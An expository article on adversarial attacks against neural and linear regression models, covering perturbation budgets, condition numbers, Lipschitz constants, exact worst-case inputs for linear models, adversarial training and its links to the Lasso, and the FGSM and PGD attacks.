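# Instability of neural regression models and the adversarial attacks that exploit it

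## What instability means and how an attack is stated as a maximisation

A regression model is a function f that predicts one or more real numbers from an input x, such as the price of a house from its size and location, or the right position for a drone's centre of mass from its speed and pitch. A neural network trained for regression can have a small average error and still change its prediction greatly when its input changes slightly. An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for the small input change that harms the prediction most. Most research on such attacks concerns classifiers, which choose a label instead of predicting a number. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, found little work on regression and proposed that attacks there are a symptom of "numerical instability" in the function the network has learned.

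House prices make a convenient example. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, imagine a surveyor who values homes with a trained model, and an owner 4 km from the nearest station who reports a shorter distance to get a higher valuation. Suppose the model has two features, floor area x₁ in units of 10 m² and distance to the station x₂ in kilometres, and predicts a price in thousands of pounds with these made-up coefficients:

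f(x) = 200 + 40x₁ − 30x₂

For a house of 100 m² at 4 km, x = (10, 4) and the prediction is 480. If the house would sell for 470, the target y is 470, the residual f(x) − y is 10, and the squared loss is 10² = 100. Training usually makes the squared loss small.

The gradient of f lists how fast the prediction changes with each feature. Here it is (40, −30) at every input because the model is linear, but in a neural network it varies with the input. The gradient of the loss is 2(f(x) − y) times the gradient of f, or (800, −600) for this house. A model with several outputs has one gradient per output, and the matrix with these gradients as its rows is the Jacobian.

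### Budgets, norms and dual norms

If there were no limit on the changes, an owner would claim that the house is next door to the station, but Benfield and colleagues point out that a surveyor would easily spot that lie. The adversary therefore has a budget, ε, which limits the size of the change as measured by an L_p norm. L_1 is the sum of the absolute changes, L_2 is the ordinary length of the change, and L_∞ is the largest absolute change to any one feature. The inputs within ε of the clean input x form the ball of radius ε, which for two features is a diamond under L_1, a disc under L_2 and a square under L_∞. With ε = 0.1, L_∞ lets the owner misreport the area by 1 m² and the distance by 100 m at the same time, while L_1 limits the sum of the two absolute changes to 0.1.

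Whether a change of size ε is small depends on the units of each input. Nguyen and Raff normalise every feature with statistics from the training set before they allow a change of 0.1. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) do something similar in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, for a network that steers a small glider. One of its inputs runs from −0.93 to −0.07 and another from 0.48 to 41.7, so without rescaling, the same ε would be a large disturbance to the first and a trivial one to the second.

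For a linear function, the most that a budget of ε can move the prediction is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which is the L_q norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) defines the dual norm as the largest effect that a change of L_p size 1 can have. An L_∞ budget pairs with the L_1 norm of the gradient, here 40 + 30 = 70, so ε = 0.1 can shift the valuation by 7, or £7,000. With the same ε, an L_2 budget pairs with the L_2 norm, which is 50, and can shift it by £5,000. An L_1 budget pairs with the L_∞ norm, which is 40, and can shift it by £4,000. For a curved function, the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives an upper limit instead. Two outputs differ by at most the L_p distance between the inputs times the largest dual norm that the gradient reaches anywhere.

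### Three measures of instability

In the simplest definition, a model is stable at x if no input within the budget moves the prediction by more than a fixed output tolerance τ. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adopts this definition from Nguyen and Raff, and *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) calls the same condition standard robustness. Under the L_∞ budget of 0.1, the house model meets the condition with τ = 10 but not with τ = 5. Someone who knows what a £5,000 mistake costs has to choose τ, because it can't be derived mathematically.

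Numerical analysts instead measure instability as a rate. The absolute condition number of f at x is the largest ratio of output change to input change as the changes shrink to zero. For a smooth function, it equals the norm of the Jacobian, as the University of Utah's *Lecture notes* state. If the function has a single output, this is the dual norm of the gradient. The relative condition number, the version in *What Is a Condition Number?* (2020), compares percentage changes. It equals the absolute condition number multiplied by the size of x and divided by the size of f(x). In the L_2 norm, the house has an absolute condition number of 50 and a relative one of about 1.1, so a 1% change to the input moves the price by at most about 1.1%.

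The local Lipschitz constant is the smallest K such that, for inputs in the ball of radius ε around x, the output changes by at most K times the input change. Casadio and colleagues compare each input in the ball with x alone. Others compare every pair of inputs in the ball, which gives a K at least as large. For a smooth function, this pairwise constant is the largest Jacobian norm in the ball. Many networks are not smooth because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, and so have kinks where no derivative exists. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) handles a kink by using the derivatives just beside it and their weighted averages.

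The measures can give very different results, even for functions of one variable. This table uses a clean input of x = 1, a budget of 0.1 and the pairwise Lipschitz constant.

| Function | Absolute condition number | Relative condition number | Local Lipschitz constant | Largest output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 100 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| x − 0.999 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 up to x = 1.05, then rising with slope 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
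| 1 up to x = 1.05, then rising with slope 10,000 to 1.01, then flat | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The textbook chapter *Problems and conditioning* gives the standard formulas for the relative numbers in the first two rows. Multiplying by a constant has relative condition number 1, and adding c has |x|/|x + c|. By that measure, x − 0.999 is a thousand times worse than 100x. An adversary with an absolute budget and a squared loss would rank 100x as the less stable, because the same budget moves 100x by 10 and x − 0.999 by 0.1. The relative number is more useful when errors matter as percentages, since a prediction that goes from 0.001 to 0.101 has grown about a hundredfold.

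The third function is flat at the clean input and has a cliff a short way off. Neither condition number reflects the cliff, because both depend only on how f behaves at vanishingly small distances. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly notes that, in classifiers, a low loss or a wide margin at one input does not limit how fast the scores change around it. In the fourth row, the Lipschitz constant wrongly suggests instability, because the slope is enormous even though the prediction never moves by more than 0.01.

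Casadio and colleagues explain the one-way relation behind that last row. A model with constant K meets the tolerance τ = Kε, but a model that meets a tolerance may have no useful K. They also trained small image classifiers against violations of each condition and checked them with a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in the ball. Training against Lipschitz violations produced networks that provably met the tolerance on 100% of test images of clothing and 97% of traffic signs. The figures were 65.8% and 24% for training on the tolerance itself, and 0.5% and 0% for ordinary training. None of the networks satisfied the Lipschitz condition at any image, so the stricter condition worked well as a training target but could not be certified.

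Computing the exact local Lipschitz constant is NP-complete, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), so practitioners use upper bounds or estimates such as CLEVER, which samples gradient norms near the input and extrapolates from them to the maximum. A single global constant is easier to state, but Nguyen and Raff object that it fits only the steepest region of the function and is far too loose to protect the flatter regions.

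### Conditioning is not rounding error

"Numerical instability" is a slightly unfortunate name here, because numerical analysts separate the conditioning of a function from the stability of the algorithm that computes it. Conditioning describes how the exact output changes when the input changes. Stability concerns the errors, usually rounding errors, that arise during the computation, and *What is Numerical Stability?* (2020) calls it "a property of an algorithm rather than the problem being solved".

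The textbook chapter *Stability* gives an example of a well-conditioned problem solved by an unstable algorithm. The equation x² − (10⁶ + 10⁻⁶)x + 1 = 0 has the roots 10⁶ and 10⁻⁶. The problem is well conditioned because the roots are far apart, so small changes to the coefficients barely change them. But the quadratic formula finds the small root by subtracting two nearly equal numbers of about a million, which loses most of the sixteen digits that a computer carries. Dividing 1 by the large root gives the small one accurately. No change of algorithm helps with x − 0.999 near x = 1, because the digits are lost when x is rounded, before any algorithm starts.

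Nguyen and Raff blur the numerical instability of an algorithm with the conditioning of a function. They introduce numerical instability as something an algorithm has, and their footnoted example is the log-sum-exp trick, a rearrangement used to compute the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) explains that, without the trick, the exponentials can exceed the largest number that the machine can store. The fault lies in the algorithm and not in the function, since changing every input by at most ε changes the function's output by at most ε. Their hypothesis, however, is about the learned function f, and everything they measure is conditioning in the broad sense, a large response to a small change of input.

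Rounding in double precision changes the house valuation by less than a millionth of a penny, while the attack changes it by £7,000 and would work just as well in exact arithmetic, so rounding does not explain the instability. More digits or a better formula can fix an unstable algorithm but not a badly conditioned network, where the function itself has to change.

Some later papers use the numerical analysts' vocabulary more strictly. *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (2023) treats worst-case sensitivity to input changes as a conditioning problem and tries to lower the network's condition number during training. *Adversarial Ink* (2023) borrows the idea of backward error, the smallest change to the input that would account for a given output. Numerical analysts multiply the backward error by the condition number to estimate the error in the result. In an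 attack, the adversary chooses that input change deliberately. The experiments in *Adversarial Ink* suggested that realistic attacks very likely existed for every image, so the condition number could be used to compare sensitivities but not to mark any input as safe.

### The attack problem

Given a clean input x, its target y and a budget ε, the adversary's problem is to

maximise (f(x′) − y)² over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε,

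where the double bars stand for the L_p norm. Any x′ that reaches the maximum is an optimal adversarial input. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that regression had "no formal definitions" of an attack, but the formula is now fairly standard. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, call the corresponding average over random inputs a widely adopted measure, and Kessler and colleagues place the same maximisation inside the training of their drone controller, so that the network learns from the worst inputs the search can find.

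Instability limits how far an attack can raise the loss. Let r be the clean residual and d the change in the prediction, so that the loss after the attack is (r + d)². If D is the largest absolute change that the budget allows, the maximum loss is at most (|r| + D)². For the house, r = 10 and D = 7 under the L_∞ budget, and the attack raises the loss from 100 to 17² = 289. *H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) gives a similar bound for bounded predictions and targets, the clean loss plus a constant times D.

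A completely insensitive model that overvalued the house by £17,000 would also have a loss of 289, even without an attack. A high loss under attack is therefore weak evidence of instability unless the clean loss is also known. Casadio and colleagues object to robustness conditions that refer to y because these penalise a network that is stable but wrong. They prefer to compare f(x′) with f(x).

The opposite combination, a good average error and a large D, also occurs. Earlier theory had shown that a model that fits noisy training data exactly can still reach the best possible rate of average error, but Peng and Yang show that it cannot do so under attack. The fitted function has to jump to the noisy value at each training point, and the adversary only needs to move the input onto the worst such point within the ball. More training data puts more of these points within reach and can therefore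 make the error under attack worse, which Peng and Yang call the "curse of sample size". Their theorems cover all methods that fit the data this closely, including over-parameterised networks, but they say only that this effect may be a key factor in the fragility of real networks.

If f is continuous, a worst input always exists in the ball with its boundary, because the extreme value theorem guarantees that a continuous function reaches a maximum on a closed and bounded set. The usual networks, built from sums, products and ReLUs, are continuous. Nguyen and Raff, and Yu and colleagues, write the constraint with a strict inequality, < ε, which excludes the boundary, so a maximum may not exist. For example, if f(x) = x, the clean input and target are both 0, and ε = 0.1, the loss approaches 0.01 as x′ approaches 0.1, but no permitted x′ reaches that value. The loss then has a least upper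 bound but no maximum. In practice this is only a slip of notation, because both papers attack with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), whose single step has L_∞ size exactly ε and so lands on the boundary.

With the boundary restored, the maximum loss in the same example is 0.01, and two inputs reach it, 0.1 and −0.1. "Argmax" denotes the set of all such inputs. Yu and colleagues write the adversarial example as equal to the argmax, which is accurate only when the set has a single member. It may have more for several reasons, including symmetry. Benfield and colleagues treat the adversary's best answers as a set and assume that the adversary picks whichever member hurts the model's owner most. In the plain maximisation, all members give the same squared loss, but they can affect people differently, since one may lead the model to overvalue a house and another to undervalue it by the same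 amount.

### No boundary to cross

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. An attack succeeds only if it changes that label, so the distance from the input to the nearest class boundary is a natural threshold for the attack's budget. Balda and colleagues calculate this threshold for a linear approximation of the classifier. The budget must be at least the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, divided by the dual norm of the gap's gradient. If the gap is 0.3 and the norm is 2, a budget below 0.15 cannot change the label under this approximation.

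Regression has no decision boundary for an attack to cross, so damage is a matter of degree. A larger perturbation budget never lowers the maximum loss and usually raises it. Balda and colleagues observe that maximising the change in output is enough to attack a regression model, whereas in classification a large change in the scores may move the input further from the boundary and leave the label unchanged. Nguyen and Raff point out that the provable defences they knew of require predictions to stay exactly the same under small perturbations. This is reasonable for labels but useless for regression, because only a constant model could satisfy it.

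*A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) imposes a threshold by requiring an attack on an image-based regression network to move the output by at least a chosen amount. Sometimes the application suggests the amount. Kessler and colleagues, for example, want their drone to stay within a set distance of a target path. The direction of the error can matter too. The maximisation above is untargeted, so it treats undervaluation and overvaluation alike. The homeowner in Benfield and colleagues' example wants a particular higher price, so the adversary minimises the distance between the prediction and that price.

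### What the adversary knows, and what stays fixed

Nguyen and Raff give their adversary the model, its weights and the training data, which makes the attack white-box; a black-box attacker has no inside information about the network. The adversary also needs y to compute the loss, but someone without y could maximise |f(x′) − f(x)| instead. Even full knowledge of a network does not reveal its worst input, so FGSM and its many-step relative, projected gradient descent (PGD), search for that input and may not find it.

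The formula also holds y fixed while x changes. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge in a footnote that this is "not absolutely true" but assume it for simplicity. The assumption is exactly right for the homeowner who lies on the form, because the house has not changed and 470 remains the correct price. If a builder really adds a square metre, the true price changes too, so part of the change in the prediction is correct. Peng and Yang also measure error against the true value at the clean input, so even a model identical to the true function has an error under attack wherever that function is not flat. In their theory, when the true function is smooth enough, the best achievable error contains a term proportional to the square of the budget that no amount of training data removes.

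## A linear model, where the worst input can be found exactly

A linear model predicts f(x) = w·x + b, where w contains one weight per feature, w·x is the weighted sum of the features, and b is a constant. If the adversary adds a change δ to the clean input, the prediction moves by d = w·δ and the loss becomes (r + d)², where r is again the clean residual. The adversary therefore affects the loss only through the single number d, however many features there are.

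The dual-norm limit on that number comes from Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q‖δ‖ₚ. With a budget of ε, d can take any value from −ε‖w‖_q to ε‖w‖_q and no others. Over this interval the loss is a parabola that opens upwards, so it peaks at an end, and the end with the same sign as r gives the larger value. The worst loss is

(|r| + ε‖w‖_q)²,

with ‖w‖_q written simply as ‖w‖ from here on. For other models, (|r| + D)² is only an upper limit, because the largest available shift may be one that corrects the error. A linear model always reaches the limit, since reversing δ reverses the shift. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove the formula and extend it to convex losses in general, for which it is enough to compare the two ends of the interval.

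The most damaging change, δ, depends on p. Under L_∞, every feature with a non-zero weight moves by the full ε, upwards if its weight has the same sign as r and downwards if not. Under L_2, δ has length ε and points along w, or directly against it if r is negative. Under L_1, only the feature with the largest absolute weight moves, by the full ε. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2015) gives a formula that covers the cases in between. For a linear model, the size of each feature's change is proportional to its absolute weight raised to the power 1/(p − 1). That power falls from infinity at p = 1, where only the largest weight counts, through 1 at p = 2, to 0 at p = ∞, where all non-zero weights count equally.

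Suppose a linear model predicts house prices in units of £10,000, with weights w = (3, −4, 0) on floor area, distance from the station and the age of the front door. It overvalues a house by £10,000, so r = 1, and the budget is ε = 0.1.

| Budget | Dual norm of w | Optimal change | Worst loss | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | 4 | (0, −0.1, 0) | 1.4² = 1.96 | 1.8 |
| L_2 | 5 | (0.06, −0.08, 0) | 1.5² = 2.25 | 2.0 |
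| L_∞ | 7 | (0.1, −0.1, t), with t anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1 | 1.7² = 2.89 | 2.4 |

The last column replaces the loss with its tangent at the clean input, which is also how FGSM chooses its step. The tangent gives r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖ and omits the term ε²‖w‖², so it underestimates the worst-case loss in every row. Maximizing the tangent still gives the right change to the input, so one step of FGSM reaches the exact L_∞ maximum of a linear model's loss, provided the residual is not zero.

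In this model ‖w‖ is both the absolute condition number and the local Lipschitz constant at every input. Instability therefore fully accounts for how far the prediction can move, but the rise in the loss also depends on the clean residual r. Under the L_∞ budget, the same shift of 0.7 adds 1.89 to the loss when r = 1 but only 0.49 when r = 0. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) gives the average worst loss over Gaussian data under an L_2 budget as σ² + 2√(2/π)·σε‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖², where the residuals have mean zero and standard deviation σ. With σ = 1 and ε‖w‖ = 0.5, the attack raises the average loss from 1 to about 2.05.

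Linear models can also be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues recall that they served as the counterexample to an early idea that neural networks are vulnerable because they are nonlinear. A linear model can be vulnerable because many small weights add up. If a model has 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01, changing one feature by 0.1 moves the prediction by only 0.001. But the weights have an L_1 norm of 10, so an attack with an L_∞ budget of 0.1, which can change every feature by that amount, can move the prediction by 1. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.03.

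### When several inputs are equally bad

Under an L_2 budget, the optimal input is unique if r and w are both non-zero, because only a change parallel to w attains equality in Hölder's inequality. Under the same condition, the optimal input is also unique for every L_p budget with 1 < p < ∞, and Lyu's formula gives the change.

If r = 0, two opposite changes tie for the highest loss. In the example, (0.06, −0.08, 0) and (−0.06, 0.08, 0) then both give a loss of 0.25. Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023) overlook this case in *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs*. They derive the optimal change for the squared loss under L_2 and L_∞ and treat it as unique, using a formula that multiplies the change by the sign of the residual. Under the common convention that the sign of zero is zero, the formula leaves the input unchanged when r = 0, and that input has the lowest loss in the ball. FGSM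 fails in the same way because the loss gradient 2rw is zero there.

Under L_∞, a feature with zero weight can take any allowed value. The owner of the house can misreport the age of the front door by any amount up to the budget without affecting the valuation, so the optimal inputs form a line segment. Under L_1, ties arise when several features share the largest absolute weight. With w = (4, −4) and r = 1, the adversary can use the budget on the first feature, on the second, or on any split such as (0.05, −0.05), and the loss is always 1.96. If all the weights are zero, every point in the ball is optimal under any norm.

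### A test for uniqueness

Even when the worst input is unique, the loss can have a second, lower local maximum. With the same weights and L_2 budget but r = 0.2, the best change raises the loss from 0.04 to 0.7² = 0.49. The opposite change takes the residual to −0.3 and the loss to 0.09. Any small move from there within the ball lowers the loss, so this point is also a local maximum, and a search that starts at random in the ball can climb to it. In general, a lower peak of this kind exists when the residual is non-zero and |r| is less than ε‖w‖, because the adversary can then push the prediction past the target.

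Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, give a condition that guarantees a unique L_2 optimum. They study image classifiers, but their argument applies to any smooth loss that is convex in the input within the ball, which the squared loss of a linear model is. At an optimum, δ has length ε and points along the loss gradient at the changed input. Recomputing the gradient there and rescaling it to length ε therefore returns the same δ. Mehouachi and Jabari prove that repeating this operation leads to a single answer from any starting point if

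K = 2ε × (largest curvature of the loss in the ball) / (size of its gradient at the clean input)

is less than 1. The curvature is the norm of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives with respect to the input.

For the linear model, the gradient has size 2|r|‖w‖ and the curvature is 2‖w‖² everywhere, so K = 2ε‖w‖/|r|. In the worked example, K is 2 × 0.1 × 5 / 1 = 1, which just fails the test. With r = 0.2, K is 5. The optimum is unique in both cases, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is also stricter than needed to rule out the lower peak, which exists only when K is above 2. K grows without limit as r approaches zero, but the two peaks tie only at r = 0, where the gradient is zero and K is undefined.

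### Is the linear case hard?

Adversarial training chooses the weights that minimise the average worst loss over the training data. For most models, this requires searching for the worst input at every training step. For the linear model, no search is needed, and training minimises the average of (|r| + ε‖w‖)² directly. This average is convex in w and b, because |r| and ‖w‖ are convex and squaring a non-negative convex function keeps it convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so Ribeiro and colleagues could use a general-purpose convex solver.

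Lyu and colleagues concluded in 2015 that an exact solution "appears to be hard" even for linear regression. One of their reasons was that finding the worst input means maximising a convex function, which is difficult in general. This reasoning holds when the model has several outputs, as theirs can because it uses a weight matrix. The residual is then a vector, and under L_∞ the worst change has to be found among the corners of a cube, which double in number with every added feature. With a single output, the residual is a number that varies over an interval, so only the two ends need to be compared.

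They also argued that a first-order approximation of the loss makes the training problem non-convex. For one output and the squared loss, the approximation is r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖, the ordinary loss plus a penalty on its gradient. This sum is indeed not convex in general. Adding the ε²‖w‖² term that the approximation omits gives (|r| + ε‖w‖)², which is convex, so for a single output the exact training problem is easier than the approximate one.

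### Kinks in the worst-case loss

The worst-case loss is convex but not smooth, and Danskin's theorem relates its kinks to the ties. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the theorem for losses that are convex and continuously differentiable in the weights, with a closed and bounded set of allowed inputs. Each optimal input gives a gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights, computed with that input held fixed. All weighted averages of these gradients form the subdifferential, the set of slopes with which a straight line or plane can touch the worst-case loss from below. At a given setting of the weights, the worst-case loss is smooth if the optimal inputs all give the same gradient and has a kink if they don't.

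A model with one feature and no constant is enough to check this. Let x = 1, y = 1 and ε = 0.1, so the worst-case loss is (|w − 1| + 0.1|w|)². At w = 1 the residual is zero, and the inputs 1.1 and 0.9 are equally bad. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to w is 2(wx′ − y)x′, which is 2 × 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.22 at x′ = 1.1 and 2 × (−0.1) × 0.9 = −0.18 at x′ = 0.9. Differentiating the worst-case loss directly gives the same values, 0.22 just to the right of w = 1 and −0.18 just to the left, as the theorem implies.

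The other kinks in (|r| + ε‖w‖)² also occur where several inputs tie for worst. With an L_∞ budget, ‖w‖ is the L_1 norm of the weights, which has a kink wherever a weight is zero. With an L_1 budget, it is the largest absolute weight, which has a kink where two weights share the largest absolute value. With an L_2 budget, it is the L_2 norm, which has a kink only where all the weights are zero. Not every tie produces a kink. If r and w are both zero, every input in the ball is optimal, but they all give a gradient of zero, so the worst-case loss is smooth there.

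In the one-feature model, w = 1 is also the minimum, since the loss rises on both sides. Minima often lie on kinks, because a kink can remain the lowest point when the data change slightly, whereas the minimum of a smooth curve would move. Training therefore often ends at a tie. Training against L_∞ attacks tends to set some weights to exactly zero, and training against L_1 attacks tends to make the largest weights equal, because lowering one of them below the others does not reduce the norm further.

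Kinks also affect training. The usual procedure finds one worst input and adjusts the weights against the loss gradient there. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the paper that made PGD training standard, includes an appendix that uses Danskin's theorem to derive that this step always points downhill on the worst-case loss if the gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. The error in the 2017 proof is to infer that because the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient, it falls in the opposite direction, when at a kink it can rise in both.

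The problem also occurs in a linear model. Take x = (1, 0), y = 1 and w = (1, 1), again with no constant, under an L_2 budget of 0.1. The residual is zero and the worst loss is 0.0200. The two optimal inputs give gradients of about (0.303, 0.020) and (−0.263, 0.020). With a step size of 0.1, moving against the first gradient raises the worst loss to 0.0287, because it changes the first weight, which already fits the data. The weighted average that cancels the first components is (0, 0.020), and moving against it with the same step size lowers the worst loss slightly, to 0.01996. The worst loss has a kink at w, and finding a direction that lowers it here requires the gradients from both optimal inputs.

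Latorre and colleagues built a training method on this idea. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, the set of optimal inputs can be infinite, so the method approximates the steepest descent direction from a limited number of them. Early in training on a standard set of small images, it improved robustness faster than PGD training. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common rescaling of internal values. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

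For linear models the practical harm is limited. A gradient from a single optimal input is always a subgradient, and subgradient methods can approach the minimum of a convex function even though some steps increase its value. Cao and colleagues prove such a result for networks of learners that train together on strongly convex losses, such as the squared loss plus a penalty on the squared weights. With a small fixed step size, the learners end up near the best weights, within a margin that depends on the step size. Using approximate attacks instead of the exact worst inputs adds to this margin a term proportional to the attack budget.

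### What training does to the weights

Statisticians have long discouraged large weights by adding a penalty to the squared loss. Ridge regression penalises the squared L_2 norm of the weights and the Lasso penalises their L_1 norm, each multiplied by a constant λ. Adversarial training includes ‖w‖ inside its loss instead of adding a separate penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues worked out when adversarial training gives the same results as these methods.

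Expanding the square gives r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖² for each training point. The middle term is the difficult one because it depends on both the residual and the size of the weights. Suppose that the targets are positive, each feature averages zero over the training data, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target in absolute value. Then |r| is the target minus the prediction. The predictions average zero, so the average of |r| is the average target, and the middle term averages to a constant times ‖w‖. With an L_∞ budget, the solution is then also a Lasso solution for some λ, though no formula converts ε into λ. With an L_2 budget, it is a ridge solution. If the features are distributed symmetrically around zero, the solutions still approximately match without the other conditions.

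Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten features such as age and blood pressure. As they varied the budget and λ, L_∞ training and the Lasso produced almost identical sequences of weights. L_2 training resembled ridge regression except at large budgets, where it set all the weights to zero, which ridge regression does not do. They prove that zero weights are optimal exactly when ε ≥ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σ |yᵢ|, where the sums are over the training points and ‖·‖ is the adversary's norm.

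At small budgets the methods differ more. With more features than training points, many sets of weights usually fit the training data exactly, and the one with the smallest dual norm is the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge regression approaches the L_2 version of it only as λ shrinks to zero. Adversarial training reaches the interpolator exactly for every budget up to a positive threshold, but not above it. In the one-feature model above, adversarial training gives w = 1 for every ε below 1 and w = 0 for every ε above 1, while ridge regression gives w = 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for λ = 0.1. In the expanded square, a small residual r adds about 2ε|r|‖w‖ to the loss, and the smaller weights it allows reduce the loss by an amount proportional to ε²|r|. When ε is small, the increase is larger than the reduction, so an exact fit gives the lower loss. In simulations with 60 training points and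 200 features, the ordinary training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold.

Below the threshold, every training residual is exactly zero, so every training point has two opposite worst inputs under an L_2 budget. Training on small attacks therefore creates ties for the worst input, a case that Cao and colleagues overlook.

Training against attacks can lead to a perfect fit of noisy data, which Peng and Yang show is harmful under attack. The two results are compatible because the theorem of Ribeiro and colleagues concerns the worst loss on the training points, while Peng and Yang's concerns new inputs and a growing amount of data. For new inputs, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the gap between the square roots of the attacked and the clean average loss. The bound is proportional to the test budget divided by the threshold, so a high threshold is good for robustness. In all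 five of their test settings, the threshold grew relative to the typical size of an input as they added features. This protection depends on matching norms. For an interpolator with the smallest L_2 norm under an L_∞ attack, the corresponding bound grows with the square root of the number of features.

Adversarial training also has a practical advantage over the Lasso. The standard guarantee on the Lasso's error requires a λ proportional to the noise level in the targets, which is usually unknown. The corresponding guarantee for L_∞ training requires a budget above a ratio with the noise in both numerator and denominator, so doubling the noise does not change the required budget. With enough data and Gaussian noise, this budget is above the interpolation threshold, so the guarantee applies to models that do not fit the noise exactly.

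The square-root Lasso, which uses the square root of the average squared residual instead of the average, was already known to share this advantage. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, show that adversarial training and the square-root Lasso belong to one family. In distributionally robust regression, the adversary may alter the whole distribution of the training data, within a limit on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data move. They prove that this is the same as an ordinary attack in which the training points share a budget. The adversary gives point i a budget tᵢ, the loss there becomes (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖w‖)², and the limit applies to a kind of average of the tᵢ that depends on the order of the Wasserstein distance. At infinite order, the limit applies to each point separately,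 which gives adversarial training. At order 2, it applies to the root mean square of the tᵢ, which gives the square-root Lasso if input changes are measured in the L_∞ norm. Below order 2, the worst loss is infinite for any non-zero weights.

The adversary can do more damage if it can share its budget across points. At order 2, the best attack gives each point a budget proportional to the size of its residual. Suppose two points have residuals of 1 and 3, and an equal split of the budget moves each prediction by 0.5. The average loss is then (1.5² + 3.5²)/2 = 7.25, compared with about 7.49 under the best split. If both residuals are zero, every split that uses the full budget does equal damage, so there are also ties in which point to attack.

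Stefansson and colleagues extend the main properties to every order from 2 to infinity. Small budgets lead to minimum-norm interpolation when there are more features than data points, large budgets lead to zero weights, and the budget can be chosen without knowing the noise. With n training points and a suitable budget, the average squared error of the predictions at those points, measured against the noiseless targets, shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. It shrinks as fast as 1/n if only a few of the true weights are non-zero and the features are not too strongly correlated.

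## A small neural network, where searching for the worst input can fail

The squared loss of a linear model with one output has at most two peaks in the ball, but the loss of a network with ReLUs can have many more. Each ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as none switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is a continuous function made of linear pieces that meet where a ReLU switches. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the number of pieces that is proportional to n^(hd), for h hidden layers of n ReLUs each and d inputs. For two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each and ten inputs, the limit is on the order of 10⁴⁰.

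On any one piece, the squared loss is the square of a linear function, so it is convex and can't peak inside the piece. The peaks lie on the edge of the ball or where pieces meet. They can differ in height, and an algorithm that climbs from one starting point reaches at most one of them.

### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss L at the clean input, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every feature by the full budget in that direction:

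x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x)).

FGSM is the best possible attack on the linear approximation to the loss under an L_∞ budget, so it is exact whenever the loss is linear over the ball. It is also exact for a ReLU network with the squared loss if the residual is not zero and the whole ball fits inside one linear piece, because the network is a linear model there. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that it is exact for logistic regression too. They argued that ordinary networks behave linearly enough for a single step to do great damage, which is a weaker claim than that the step finds the maximum loss.

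PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ))).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. Under L_∞, the projection limits each feature's change to ε. Under L_2, it shortens the whole change to length ε if it is longer. The simplest version, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes it, starts at the clean input and keeps α constant. Many implementations instead start at a random point in the ball, which *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) explains as an attempt to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. With random restarts, the attacker repeats the search from several random points and keeps the worst result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD on image classifiers, uses typical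 settings of 20 steps, α = 0.25ε and three restarts.

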